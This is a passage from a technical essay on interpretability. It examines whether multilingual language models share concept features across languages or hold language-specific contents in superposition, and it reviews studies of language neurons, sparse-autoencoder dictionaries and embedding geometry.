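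If we ignore the constants, the lower formula gives about 400 dimensions for the joint code and 344 for the composed code when 10 concepts are active. With 100 active concepts, it gives about 15,000 and 10,160. The composed code has only 10,010 features, so superposition would not help it there. The totals shouldn't be taken literally, but the ratios, 1.2 and 1.5, are the same as before. With a weaker decoder, both codes need many more dimensions, but the advantage of sharing grows little.

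*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) describes a related tradeoff between the size of a dictionary and the number of entries needed to describe an input. Someone who always saw a tree next to a sidewalk could save space with the single word "sidewalktree". But to mention a tree on its own, they would also need a word like "nosidewalk", and would end up with as many words as before and longer descriptions. "Dog in French" is similar to "sidewalktree", since dogs and French can each occur without the other.

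Peng and colleagues prove that if every combination of features occurs, any smaller dictionary that still describes them all exactly must use at least twice as many entries on some inputs. Joint features don't meet this condition, because "dog in French" never occurs with "bridge in Korean". If each joint direction is the sum of a concept part and a language part, the composed dictionary can therefore be a tenth of the size and use 101 entries where the joint one uses 100.

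Some evidence suggests that dictionaries settle on reusable entries. Peng and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders of up to 131,072 entries on two text-embedding models. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 entries had matches in every larger one. This is evidence about how best to describe existing activations, not about whether a network short of dimensions would learn to produce such activations.

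### What joint features cost in neurons

The joint codes that use the fewest dimensions need extra neurons in later layers. Suppose English "dog" and French *chien* are an antipodal pair, with English positive and French negative. A weighted sum gives the two languages opposite signs, so it cannot detect a dog in either language. Detecting both takes two ReLU units, which compute ReLU(*t*) + ReLU(−*t*), where *t* is the position along the shared dimension. Two units are also enough for ten languages in five dimensions, because only one of the five positions is ever non-zero and the network can add them up first. All 10,000 concepts would need 20,000 ReLU units if each unit does only one job. In the composed code, a linear readout can already recover "dog", so this step needs no neurons.

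A network could also leave the languages separate and repeat its later computations in each of them. A linear step can sometimes serve both languages of a pair, since it preserves the minus sign, but a step that needs a neuron cannot. For example, a neuron that should be active when two on-off features are both present can compute ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1), which is 1 if both are on and 0 otherwise. If the French versions of the two features have the value −1, the same neuron gives 0 when both are present. The network then needs a second neuron for French, with the signs reversed, and ten neurons for ten languages.

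If each neuron computes one thing, the joint code needs ten times as many neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows that a network can sometimes compute more features than it has neurons. In the paper's construction, each neuron reads a random subset of the inputs and has a bias of −1, so it is active when at least two of its inputs are on. Averaging the neurons that read both feature A and feature B shows whether both are present. Other active features cause some false signals, but these mostly average out if few features are active. Errors would still build up over many layers, so the construction alternates computing layers with layers that clean up the interference.

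With *m* features per layer, of which at most *s* are active, the network needs a width of about *m*^(2/3) × *s*², ignoring logarithms. If *s* stays the same, ten times as many features need 10^(2/3), or about 4.6, times as many neurons. By this estimate, repeating a computation in ten languages takes less than half as many neurons as in the simple count.

This is a rough estimate for the worked example, because the result is asymptotic and concerns on-off features. It also describes just one construction that works. A better one might lower the factor, particularly if it exploited the fact that only one language is active at a time. The construction saves neurons only when very few features are active. For 10,000 features, *m*^(2/3) × *s*² is smaller than *m* only if *s* is below about 5, and for 100,000 features only if *s* is below about 7. With 100 active concepts, using one neuron per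 computation would take fewer neurons, and the factor would return to 10.

Hänni and colleagues also doubt that a network can use the exponential number of features that a layer could hold in principle. They expect a network of width *d* to both store and compute with only about *d*² features. At that limit, 100,000 features need a width of about 316 and 10,010 features need about 100, so sharing reduces the required width by a factor of 3.2, about twice the factor from the compressed-sensing estimate.

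Hänni and colleagues' construction also reduces one disadvantage of composition. The French article before *chien* depends on both the concept and the language, which seems to favour a joint feature for "dog in French". That feature is simply "dog" and "French" together, and they prove that if the inputs are sparse enough, a single layer can make every pair of features available to a linear readout, using a number of neurons that grows only as a power of the logarithm of *m*. A sufficiently wide layer with random weights already does this. A composed code can therefore supply joint features to later layers.

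Finding "dog in French" with a linear probe therefore doesn't show that the model uses that combination. Hänni and colleagues make this point about probes in general, because a layer can make a combination readable without being trained to compute it.

### How training would divide the dimensions

The calculations so far estimate how many dimensions would be enough, but a real layer has a fixed number, and training has to divide them among features of very unequal value. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* derives a rule for this division. Among features that each get part of a dimension, a little more capacity for any one would reduce the loss by the same amount. A feature gets a full dimension to itself if a little more capacity would still reduce the loss by more than that once it has one, and it gets none if even the first bit of capacity would reduce the loss by less. The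 rule holds for any measure of capacity under which more capacity never increases the loss and every division of the total is possible.

The paper works this out for a small network with quadratic neurons. Its features are independent, and an importance *vᵢ* gives the effect of each on the output. The share that feature *i* receives is

*Cᵢ* = (*κ* − 1)/(*κ* − 3) × *vᵢ*/*λ* − 2/(*κ* − 3),

with values below 0 counting as 0 and values above 1 counting as 1. Here *λ* is the threshold, which depends on how many dimensions there are to divide. The kurtosis *κ* measures how much a feature's variation comes from rare, large values. For the features in the paper, which are uniformly distributed when active, it is 1.8 divided by the density. If the density is above 0.6, *κ* is below 3 and features get a full dimension or none. Sparser features can get a fraction.

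We can use this formula to compare one shared "dog" feature with ten joint ones, again with original arithmetic. If the shared feature has a density of 0.01, an importance of 1 and a threshold of *λ* = 10, its kurtosis is 180 and it receives 0.090 of a dimension. Suppose we split it into ten joint features with a density of 0.001 each. The formula assumes that all inputs have the same variance, so a feature that is ten times rarer also has a tenth of the importance. Each joint feature therefore has a kurtosis of 1,800 and receives 0.0089 of a dimension. Together, the ten receive 0.089, nearly the same as the shared feature. The network's loss also stays nearly the same, because the rarer features interfere less often.

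In this model, a shortage of dimensions does not favour sharing, even though the formula treats the ten joint features as independent. They are mutually exclusive, so they could overlap with less interference. By contrast, a language direction such as French, with a density of 0.3 and the same effect as "dog" whenever it is active, would have an importance of 30. That is well above the threshold, so it would get a full dimension. This fits the toy models' third prediction, that language directions should overlap very little with concepts. However, the quadratic network has only one output and is simpler than a language model in many other ways.

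### Seven thousand languages in thirty dimensions

Researchers have long observed that a multilingual model of fixed size gets worse at its languages as it learns more of them. They call this the curse of multilinguality, and a common explanation is that each language has less space. In *There Is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality for Embedding Space Structure*, Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026) prove that a lack of dimensions doesn't make this decline unavoidable, at least for models that turn a text into a single vector, or embedding.

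The proof concerns an ideal embedding space that satisfies three conditions:

- In every language, the similarities between concepts have the same order as in a good reference space. If "dog" is closer to "cat" than to "bark" in the reference space, *Hund* must be closer to *Katze* than to *bellen*.
- A concept is closer to its translation in any language than to any other concept in any language, including its own.
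- No two embeddings are closer together than some fixed limit, so that *Hund* and "dog" cannot simply be the same point.

The smallest number of dimensions that meets these conditions grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of languages.

Bafna and colleagues show that so few dimensions are enough by constructing such a space. They embed a concept in a language by taking the concept's vector from the reference space and appending a vector for the language in separate dimensions. The similarity between two embeddings is, up to scale, the similarity of the concepts plus the similarity of the languages. Within one language the second term is constant, so similarities keep the same order as in the reference space. The language vectors must be similar enough to keep translations close, but still distinct. The number of such vectors that fit on a sphere grows exponentially with the number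 of dimensions, so the number of dimensions need only grow logarithmically with the number of languages.

More languages need some extra room, because the versions of a single concept have to stay at least a fixed angle apart. The number of points that can do so grows at most exponentially with dimension, so the dimension needed grows at least logarithmically with the number of languages.

Bafna and colleagues also calculate that 30 extra dimensions are enough to fit 7,000 languages, roughly as many as there are in the world. They assume that different concepts have a cosine similarity below 0.9 in the reference space, and that the vectors for different languages have similarities between 0.9 and 0.99. If the language part is as long as the concept part, translations have a similarity of at least 0.95 and different concepts always have less. The construction gives all language vectors one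 large shared component and fills the other 29 dimensions at random. The similarity of a random pair of languages then falls outside the required range with a probability of about 3 in 100 million. There are about 24.5 million pairs, so the chance that any of them fails is at most 0.82. Since this is less than 1, some arrangement of the language vectors must work.

Exact readout of the same 7,000 languages from antipodal pairs would take 3,500 dimensions. In the theorem, 30 are enough because the embeddings only have to be distinguishable, and a later neuron doesn't have to read each language without interference.

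These language vectors also point in nearly the same direction, whereas the toy models suggest that they should point away from one another. The construction doesn't require this alignment. If the language part were only a fifth as long as the concept part, all three conditions could hold even for languages in opposite directions, with a similarity of at least 0.92 between translations and less than 0.91 between different concepts in the same language. The theorem therefore doesn't determine how language directions should be arranged.

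The theorem shows that keeping track of languages doesn't make a model run out of dimensions if it represents meaning the same way in every language. It doesn't show that sharing saves room, because the second condition requires translations to be close from the start. Bafna and colleagues note that the proof assumes a single set of concepts for all languages. Real languages also have concepts of their own, which could take up additional dimensions. The theorem also doesn't cover the neurons and parameters a model needs to turn text in 7,000 languages into these embeddings.

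Bafna and colleagues also trained small models to see whether the decline occurs in practice. They used text encoders with four layers and increased the number of languages step by step to 100, starting with those that have the most data. The width stayed the same throughout. They measured how well each text's 20 nearest neighbours matched those in a strong English model, how well the encoder predicted missing words, and how often a text's nearest neighbour in another language was its translation. There were eight configurations, which differed in the amount of training text, the mix of languages and the languages that counted towards the average. In four of them, every measure got worse as languages were added:

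| Total training text | Mix of languages | Average over all languages | Average over ten languages with much data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Equal | All measures worse | All measures worse |
| Fixed | Realistic | All measures worse | At least one stable or better |
| Grows with the number of languages | Equal | At least one stable or better | At least one stable or better |
| Grows with the number of languages | Realistic | All measures worse | At least one stable or better |

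In the four better configurations, the languages in the average mostly kept the same amount of training text as more languages were added. With equal shares and a growing total, for example, each language always had 50 million tokens, and some measures improved for a while. All the models had the same width, so a lack of dimensions can't explain why half of the configurations declined and the others did not. The amount of text per language explains it better. Wider models might still have declined less, but the experiment didn't test that.

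The trained encoders did not look like the ideal construction either. Bafna and colleagues measured how many dimensions the differences between translations, such as *Hund* minus "dog", effectively used. In the one configuration they examined, that number rose with the number of languages to about half of all available dimensions. They also compared the main directions of these differences with the main directions that separate concepts within a language. The two are orthogonal in the construction, but they overlapped strongly in all eight configurations of the trained encoders. For these small models, this counts against the prediction that language directions do not overlap with concept directions.

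The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the difference between two translations contains more than a language marker. In a purely composed code, *Hund* minus "dog" would equal *Katze* minus "cat", and the differences among 100 languages would span at most 99 dimensions, however many concepts the texts mentioned. If the differences vary from concept to concept, they can span many more dimensions. Joint features would cause this variation, but so would a small encoder that places translations imprecisely.

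## Recordings of neurons that respond to unrelated contents

If the toy models are a good guide, contents that never occur on the same token should often share neurons, and rare contents should share them more than common ones. Many published recordings bear on this prediction, although most of the researchers were looking for something else, usually neurons for a particular language.

### Arabic, Hebrew and Korean on 512 neurons

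In an early example, Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in a one-layer transformer that responds to Korean text, academic citations, English dialogue and HTTP requests. A token almost never belongs to two of these at once, which fits the toy models. But citations, dialogue and HTTP requests can all be in English, so the neuron mixes contents within a language as well as across languages. It therefore doesn't show that contents are more likely to share a neuron when they are in different languages.

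Bricken and colleagues also checked whether the entries in their dictionary correspond to neurons. One entry responds to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the entry was active. They found no neuron like it. Only one neuron had an Arabic example among its 20 strongest, and of the other 19, 18 were in English and one was in Cyrillic. The entry's direction draws on many neurons, 27 of which have coefficients with a magnitude of at least 0.1. The neuron whose activity correlated best with the entry responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic accounts for only a small part of its activity.

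The best match for an entry that responds to Hebrew was the same neuron, with a correlation of just 0.1. Bricken and colleagues say this makes sense as a superposition strategy because languages are essentially mutually exclusive.

A more mundane possibility is that the neuron represents "not English", a useful property to represent in a mostly English corpus. Such a neuron would respond to Arabic, Hebrew, Russian and Korean without being polysemantic. Under either explanation, other neurons must supply the information that distinguishes Arabic from Hebrew, since the layer as a whole has a separate dictionary entry for each.

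Similarity between contents may explain some mixtures in this layer better than exclusivity does. The neuron that best matches an entry for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, also responds to other kinds of computer text: code, HTML labels and parts of URLs.

The typical neuron in the layer had no clear meaning. One of the paper's authors scored neurons and dictionary entries, without knowing which was which, on how well a single explanation fitted their activity. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not even guess what it represented. The median dictionary entry scored 12, and he considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

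### A French neuron and the phrase "social security"

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used sparse probes, which are linear probes limited to a few neurons. A probe limited to one neuron identifies the neuron that best predicts a given property.

Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that are active on French text and hardly any other text. Setting one such neuron to zero raised the smallest model's average loss on French by 8%, with little effect on other languages. In the largest model, which has about 524,000 neurons instead of 12,000, removing one neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. They think that a property like "this text is French" is important enough to have a whole neuron to itself. They also warn that it is hard to prove that a neuron has only one meaning, because a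 random sample of text will miss very rare contents. The French neuron is also active on French names in English text.

They got a very different result for 21 compound words, such as "social security" and "prime factors". They looked for neurons that respond to the two words together but not to either word in other phrases, and found many. But on a wider range of text, the same neurons responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responds to "prime factors", but when they ran the model on 10 billion tokens, 16 of the neuron's 20 strongest responses were to a fragment of German words that begin with "Schönhe". Someone who saw only those 20 examples would probably think the neuron responds to German.

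Gurnee and colleagues show that the model could still tell such phrases apart by combining neurons. They found three neurons in one layer that respond to "social security", though each may respond even more strongly to other contents. The sum of the three activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed. In a simplified case, each neuron has an activation of 1 for "social security" and for ten other phrases that neither of the other two neurons responds to, and 0 for everything else. The sum is then 3 for "social security" and at most 1 for anything else. This works because only one phrase of a given length can end at any given token, so such phrases are mutually exclusive.

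This is better evidence of superposition than a mixed neuron alone, because superposition requires the mixed contents to be recoverable. Gurnee and colleagues also found indirect evidence in the weights. In an idealised construction, neurons that hold many phrases in superposition need large input weights and large negative biases. Pythia's neurons showed this pattern far more strongly in roughly the first quarter of the layers than in later layers.

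The French neuron and the compound words fit the prediction about density, since a common property has its own neuron and rare phrases share theirs. But French and "social security" differ in more than density. French is a property of a whole text, while "social security" is a pair of adjacent words. The neurons for French and similar properties are also mostly in the middle layers, and the phrase neurons are mostly in the early ones. Comparing common and rare phrases in the same layer would better isolate the effect of density.

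The phrases also point to a problem with the prediction that contents from different languages will share neurons more often. Two English phrases can't occur at the same token any more than an English phrase and a German one can. Even independent contents rarely occur together if they are sparse. Two independent on-off features that are each active on one token in a thousand are both active on one in a million. Stored as an antipodal pair, they have an average loss of 0.000002, compared with 0 if they are never active together and 0.001 if one of them is dropped. For contents this rare, exclusivity adds almost nothing to the advantage of sharing. The effect should be easier to find among fairly common contents that can occur together within a language, such as a grammatical ending and a topic.

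### How researchers pick out language neurons

Most later recordings come from searches for language neurons. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced a widely used score, language activation probability entropy (LAPE). They run text in each language through the model and record the fraction of tokens on which a neuron's activation is above zero. They then divide these fractions by their sum, so that they add up to 1, and calculate the entropy:

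LAPE = −Σₖ *p′ₖ* ln *p′ₖ*

Here *p′ₖ* is the neuron's normalised fraction for language *k*. The score is 0 if the neuron is active in only one language and reaches its maximum if the neuron is equally active in all of them. Tang and colleagues keep the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores. They also require a neuron to be active on a large fraction of tokens in at least one language, 51.5% for the largest model they tested. The following invented neurons show how the two rules work together:

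| Neuron | French | Chinese | Japanese | LAPE | Active on over 51.5% of tokens in some language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly French | 60% | 3% | 3% | 0.37 | Yes |
| Mostly French, but rarely active | 6% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.37 | No |
| Chinese and Japanese | 0% | 60% | 60% | 0.69 | Yes |
| A French verb ending and a Japanese one | 2% | 0% | 2% | 0.69 | No |
| All three languages | 40% | 40% | 40% | 1.10 | No |

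The threshold excludes the fourth neuron, which is the kind the toy models predict. LAPE finds neurons that are active through most of a text in some language, so we can learn little from it about how a model stores rare contents. Tang and colleagues also recorded neurons only on Wikipedia articles, so they were unlikely to find that a Korean neuron also responds to HTTP requests. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025), which applies LAPE to programming languages, warns that the results depend heavily on the thresholds.

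LAPE is also limited in newer models such as LLaMA-2, where each neuron multiplies a gate by a second value that can be positive or negative. One neuron could therefore write a positive value for some French content and a negative value for some Korean content, much like an antipodal pair. LAPE measures only the gate, so it would not detect the difference.

In the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, Tang and colleagues identified about 23,000 of the 2.29 million neurons as language neurons. The 1% rule fixed that total, but the counts differed widely between languages. English had 836, while Chinese, French, Spanish, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Japanese each had between 4,980 and 6,154. The seven counts add up to 34,527, so each language neuron belongs to 1.5 languages on average.

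Properties that the languages share explain many of these overlaps. About a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons were the same, which Tang and colleagues attribute to the characters the two languages share. A neuron for those characters would represent one property, so it would not be polysemantic. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026), which applies LAPE to neurons and SAE entries, also emphasizes script in its title.

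Deactivating the neurons gave similar results. Tang and colleagues set the neurons for one language to zero, asked the model questions and had GPT-4 grade its answers from 1 to 10. The average grade for French answers fell from 4.19 to 2.50 without the French neurons, to 2.57 without the Spanish neurons and to 3.56 without the Chinese neurons. French and Chinese are as mutually exclusive at any given token as French and Spanish are. The overlap therefore seems to depend on what the languages have in common, which suggests shared features more than superposition.

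It's unclear whether common languages get cleaner neurons than rare ones. The French neuron in Pythia and the missing Arabic neuron in the one-layer transformer might suggest that they do, but the transformer had only 512 neurons. LAPE found by far the fewest neurons for English, which dominates LLaMA-2's training data, but this isn't evidence of the opposite, because a count of neurons doesn't measure how clean each one is. Tang and colleagues speculate that a dominant language needs fewer neurons of its own, which would make sense if the model treats English as the default.

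### Finnish and English with and without translations

Kojima and colleagues (2024) introduced another score for language neurons, based on average precision. They take a neuron's mean activation over each sentence and rank the sentences from highest to lowest. For each Finnish sentence, they calculate what fraction of the sentences at or above that rank are Finnish, then average these fractions. If the ranking of four sentences is Finnish, English, Finnish, English, the fractions are 1 and ⅔, and the average precision is 0.83. A neuron scores 1 if every Finnish sentence ranks above all the others. With many sentences, half of them Finnish, a neuron whose activation is unrelated to language scores about 0.5.

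Leino and Tiedemann (2026), in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, used this score to study whether seeing translations makes a model share more between languages. They trained four models with 1.4 billion parameters each on 200 billion tokens, about 80% English and 20% Finnish. In one model, none of the text consisted of paired translations. In the others, pairs made up 1%, 2% or 5%. Every model got 5% of its text from the translation datasets, whether paired or not, so that the subject matter would not differ. They then scored all 132,096 neurons in each model:

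| Average precision | No pairs | 1% | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.75 for Finnish | 4,666 | 4,485 | 4,538 | 4,531 |
| At least 0.75 for English | 3,448 | 3,208 | 3,165 | 3,201 |
| At most 0.55 for both languages | 50,716 | 50,719 | 51,051 | 50,696 |

The last row shows the number of language-neutral neurons, which made up 38.4% to 38.6% of the total in every model. They were most common in layers 14 and 15 of 24, where they made up almost 60% of neurons. Language-specific neurons were most common in the first few and last few layers. Kojima and colleagues had found the same pattern in other models. So had Tang and colleagues, who counted about 7,000 language neurons in the second layer of LLaMA-2 but only about 100 in each of layers 5 to 47.

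According to Leino and Tiedemann, the share of neutral neurons barely moved because the model without translation pairs already shared as much as the others. They also measured how closely a linear transformation could match the activations for a sentence and its translation. This score peaked at about 0.7 in all four models, well above its value in an untrained one. The translation pairs may have sped up sharing early in training, but they made little difference by the end. Leino and Tiedemann suggest that a limited number of parameters might push all the models to share, or that ordinary web text might contain enough stray translations. All four models were the same size, so the experiment doesn't test whether the limit on parameters is the cause.

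The count of neutral neurons may also be a poor measure of sharing. A neuron counts as neutral if it represents "dog" in both languages, if it responds to commas, or if it responds equally to a Finnish case ending and an English idiom. If translation pairs had replaced thousands of neurons of this last kind with neurons for shared concepts, the last row of the table would look the same.

The number of language-specific neurons fell slightly with translation pairs, by 3% to 4% for Finnish and 7% to 8% for English at the 0.75 threshold. Each condition had only one model, so some of that drop could be chance. During training, the numbers fell quickly at first and then rose until the end in all four models. If a shortage of neurons steadily forced the two languages to share more of them, we might expect the numbers to keep falling. But a model also learns more about each language as it trains,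 and that knowledge could require its own neurons.

As with LLaMA-2, the less common language had more neurons, with about 35% more for Finnish than for English in the model without pairs.

### Neurons compared with dictionary entries

Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, compared neurons directly with SAE entries. They adapted LAPE to the roughly two million entries of SAEs trained on Llama 3.2 1B. An entry counted as specific to a language if it was active on more than 10% of that language's tokens and in at least 98% of its example texts. It also had to be active less than half as often in any other language. They found 540 such entries across 15 languages.

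Suppressing the entries for a language made the model worse at predicting text in that language, with relatively little effect on other languages. The effects of suppressing language neurons were less confined to the target language. Part of this difference could come from the selection rules, since Andrylie and colleagues accepted only entries specific to one language, whereas the original LAPE rule can assign a neuron to several languages.

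They also used the entries to identify the language of a text, by picking the language with the most active entries. On Llama, this was almost as accurate as fastText, a standard language classifier, while the same method with neurons performed poorly. On two Gemma 2 models, however, neurons and entries worked about equally well. Mixed neurons therefore seriously hinder language identification in Llama, but apparently not in the Gemma 2 models.

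Some entries still mix languages. One that met the criteria for Turkish also responds to verb endings common in Romance languages, and one for Japanese is strongly active on parts of Bulgarian words. Turkish and Spanish might share the property "verb ending", but it's hard to think of a property that links the Japanese and Bulgarian examples. Both entries look like the cross-language mixtures the toy models predict, although two examples can't show that such mixtures are more common than other kinds.

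*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) presents a theory in which dictionary entries become polysemantic because an SAE mixes features that are often active together. This can't explain the Japanese and Bulgarian entry, because the two languages almost never occur on the same token. But such mixing could cause an SAE to merge a language marker with the most common contents of that language, so entries that look specific to French may also represent common contents of French text.

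### Other ways to get a mixed neuron

A neuron can respond to unrelated contents even without superposition. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes such neurons to a change of basis. If a network represents "noun", "singular" and "animal" in directions that are at right angles to each other but not aligned with the axes we measure, a single coordinate can respond to all three. The paper's examples come from ResNet50, an image classifier, in which one neuron responds to lipstick and wild boars and another to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks.

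This can happen in the residual stream. In an MLP block, however, rotating the features has consequences because of the activation function. Take two features with strengths *a* and *b*, and two neurons that compute ReLU((*a* + *b*)/√2) and ReLU((*a* − *b*)/√2). The first neuron responds to both features. If only *a* is present, both neurons are active, and if only *b* is present, only the first is. Later layers can therefore distinguish the features, unless both are present. For example, *a* = *b* = 1 gives neuron values of 1.41 and 0, the same as *a* = 0 and *b* = 2.

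Mutually exclusive features never cause this error, so a network with enough neurons for every feature could still mix French and Korean contents in one neuron without harm. Even if mixtures of different languages turned out to be unusually common, that wouldn't prove that the network was short of neurons.

The random starting weights that Lecomte and colleagues describe can also cause mixing by chance. Shi and colleagues add that noise or a training penalty that favours sparse activations can preserve such overlaps. As a rough estimate of how often they arise, suppose that 100 features each settle on one of 1,000 neurons at random. They form 4,950 pairs, each with a one in 1,000 chance of sharing a neuron, so about five pairs will share one.

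If these 100 features are divided equally among ten languages, 91% of all possible pairs combine different languages, so about 91% of chance mixtures would too. A list of neurons that mix languages is therefore weak evidence for the toy models unless the proportion of cross-language mixtures is clearly above this baseline. Adding neurons should also affect chance mixtures and superposition differently. Doubling the number of neurons would halve the number of chance pairs, whereas superposition should no longer offer any benefit once every feature can have a neuron to itself.

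Bricken and colleagues compared two copies of their transformer with different starting weights. They matched each dictionary entry in one copy to the most correlated entry in the other, and did the same for neurons. The median correlation was 0.72 for dictionary entries but only 0.46 for neurons. Chance evidently has a considerable influence on which contents share a neuron, but that would also be true under superposition.

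Composition can look like superposition when researchers probe for a combination of properties. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of living female soccer players, whom a model could represent with three neurons, for "living", "female" and "soccer". A probe restricted to one neuron would do badly and one with three would do well, just as with "social security". Each neuron would also respond to a varied list of people. If a feature is simply a union, such as athletes of any sport, we can detect this by checking whether the neurons are active together, because only one sport's neuron should respond to a given athlete. This check doesn't distinguish composition from superposition, because the neurons are active together in both cases. We would have to examine what else each neuron responds to, and whether a single property explains it.

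Sometimes the property is just the spelling. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that measures of mixed neurons usually don't account for whether the different meanings share a word form. A neuron that responds to "die" in English and in German may represent the three letters. Broad categories cause a similar problem. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that in GPT-2, the sets of the 30% most strongly activated neurons for two classes of film review overlap by more than 60%, and takes this as a sign of polysemanticity. But we would expect many of the same neurons to respond, because all of these texts are English film reviews.

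A neuron may also respond to unrelated contents because the model cannot distinguish them at all. Bricken and colleagues used a calculation with four features and one on-off neuron to show how training can favour this. They also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition. The neurons were still polysemantic.

### Counting recoverable features

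Shi and colleagues argue that labels for neurons can't establish superposition. They propose showing that a stated decoder, such as a linear readout, can recover more features from a layer than the layer has neurons. This would separate superposition from most of the alternatives:

| Explanation | Independent features one can recover | Contents that share a neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition | More than there are neurons | Mainly those that rarely or never occur together |
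| Rotated basis | No more than there are neurons | Any, but exclusive ones cause no errors |
| Chance alignment | No more than there are neurons | Random pairs |
| Composition | No more than there are neurons, though they form many combinations | Varied contents with one property in common |
| Contents the model can't tell apart | No more than there are neurons | Often mutually exclusive ones |

The features counted must be independent, because combinations can inflate the count. In the earlier example of ten languages, later neurons can recover 100,000 joint features from only 10,010 parts. A fair count would leave out features that the decoder can build from others. It would also need a comparison with a network whose weights have been shuffled, because even random neurons make some combinations readable.

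Using features that never occur together can make the test too easy. Leino and Tiedemann's models have a vocabulary of 50,280 tokens and a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions. If the model can tell its tokens apart, the stream represents more features than it has dimensions even before the first layer. A more demanding test would use contents that can occur together and check whether the decoder still recovers them when they do.

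Bricken and colleagues' main dictionary comes closest to such a count. Of its 4,096 entries, 460 were never or almost never active, which leaves 3,636 for the layer's 512 neurons, or about seven per neuron. Replacing the neurons' activations with the dictionary's reconstruction preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to predicting text. On a copy of the model with shuffled weights, the same method mostly found entries for single tokens and entries that nobody could explain. If at least half of the 3,636 entries are real and independent, the layer represents more than three times as many features as it has neurons.

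The main uncertainty is how many of the entries are independent. One of the larger dictionaries for the same layer has over a hundred entries for the word "the" in different contexts, such as mathematics. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that such entries might be combinations of a token and a context. If so, a few dozen tokens and contexts could account for a very long list of entries.

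## Shared concept directions and separate language directions in language models

If a model builds *chien* from a "dog" direction and a "French" direction, it should use the same "dog" direction in other languages, and replacing only the "French" direction with another language's should produce that language's word for dog. Researchers have tested both predictions, first with averages over whole languages and later with dictionaries.

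### Language averages in XLM-R

XLM-R is a text encoder that learned to fill in missing words in 100 languages. In *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022) collected activations from each of its layers for 88 of these languages, using about 262,000 tokens for most of them. For each language, they calculated the average activation and the directions in which activations varied most around it. Describing a language this way took a median of 335 of the 768 dimensions.

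They then tested whether text in one language, A, could get by with the directions of another, B. They replaced each activation **x** with

*V_B V_Bᵀ*(**x** − **μ**) + **μ**

where the columns of *V_B* are the main directions for language B and **μ** is an average activation. This keeps only the part of **x** − **μ** that lies along B's directions. When **μ** was the average for language B, the model became much worse at predicting words in language A. When **μ** was the average for A itself, the middle layers did only moderately worse than with A's own directions. Languages therefore vary in much the same directions but around different averages. In layers 6 to 11, the typical difference between two languages' patterns of variation was no larger than a rotation by five degrees would cause.

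We would expect this if a model adds a language marker to shared concepts. But the measurements only compare how much the activations vary in each direction, so the activations for "dog" and *chien* could still have quite different positions along the same directions. Chang and colleagues point out that activations from two languages can have the same distribution along an axis while encoding different features.

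In their other experiment, they moved activations from language A towards language B by adding the difference between the two languages' average activations, and the model predicted more words from B. When they also projected the activations onto B's directions, the share of predicted tokens in B's vocabulary rose from 10% to 47%, and the share in A's vocabulary fell from 75% to 21%. (The first figure doesn't start at zero because the vocabularies overlap.) However, they measured only which language each predicted token belonged to, not whether it was the right word, so filling the gaps with random words from B would have scored just as well.

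Chang and colleagues also found axes that separate languages and axes that encode a token's position or part of speech the same way in every language. The two kinds of axes were often orthogonal, as the toy models' third prediction would suggest for language and concept directions. But Chang and colleagues warn that small sets of directions in a large space are likely to be orthogonal anyway, and that they had chosen features with little connection to each other. In 768 dimensions, two random directions are typically within about two degrees of a right angle, with a cosine of about 0.04 in magnitude.

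Languages formed loose groups by family along the axes that separate them. This doesn't fit well with the fourth prediction, that language directions point away from one another because a text is in only one language. As with the overlaps between language neurons in LLaMA-2, exclusivity alone doesn't explain why related languages are close. The model may also represent each language as a combination of features, for example French as partly "Romance" and partly "Latin script".

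### Five languages in five training mixtures

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* studies individual dictionary entries instead of averages, in models that its researchers trained for the purpose. The main models have 12 layers and about 178 million parameters, and follow the design of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The training text was in English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, in these proportions:

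| Model | English | Each of the other four languages |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly mixed | 20% | 20% |
| Half English | 50% | 12.5% |
| Mostly English | 70% | 7.5% |
| Almost all English | 90% | 2.5% |
| No English | 0% | 25% |

The researchers also trained four-layer models on simple stories in the first four of these mixtures, and analysed Llama 3.2 1B for comparison. They trained the tokenizer and the transcoders on equal amounts of each language so that neither would be biased towards English.

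Their score for sharing is a close relative of LAPE, but it counts short text sequences instead of tokens. Of the sequences that activate an entry *f*, a fraction *pₗ* is in language *l*, and the entropy is scaled so that its maximum is 1:

*H*(*f*) = −(1/ln 5) Σₗ *pₗ* ln *pₗ*

Suppose 90 of the 100 sequences that activate an entry most strongly are French, 4 are English and 2 are in each of the other three languages. The terms of the sum are 0.095 for French, 0.129 for English and 0.078 for each of the others, for a total of 0.458. Dividing by ln 5, or 1.609, gives a score of 0.28.

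Like LAPE, the score can't distinguish an entry for a shared concept from one that mixes unrelated content, and the paper reports signs of such mixing. Scores were higher over a broad sample of text than over each entry's 100 strongest sequences, mainly in the earliest layers. The researchers think many entries there respond mostly to one token but also to unrelated tokens, because the dictionary has too few entries for five languages.

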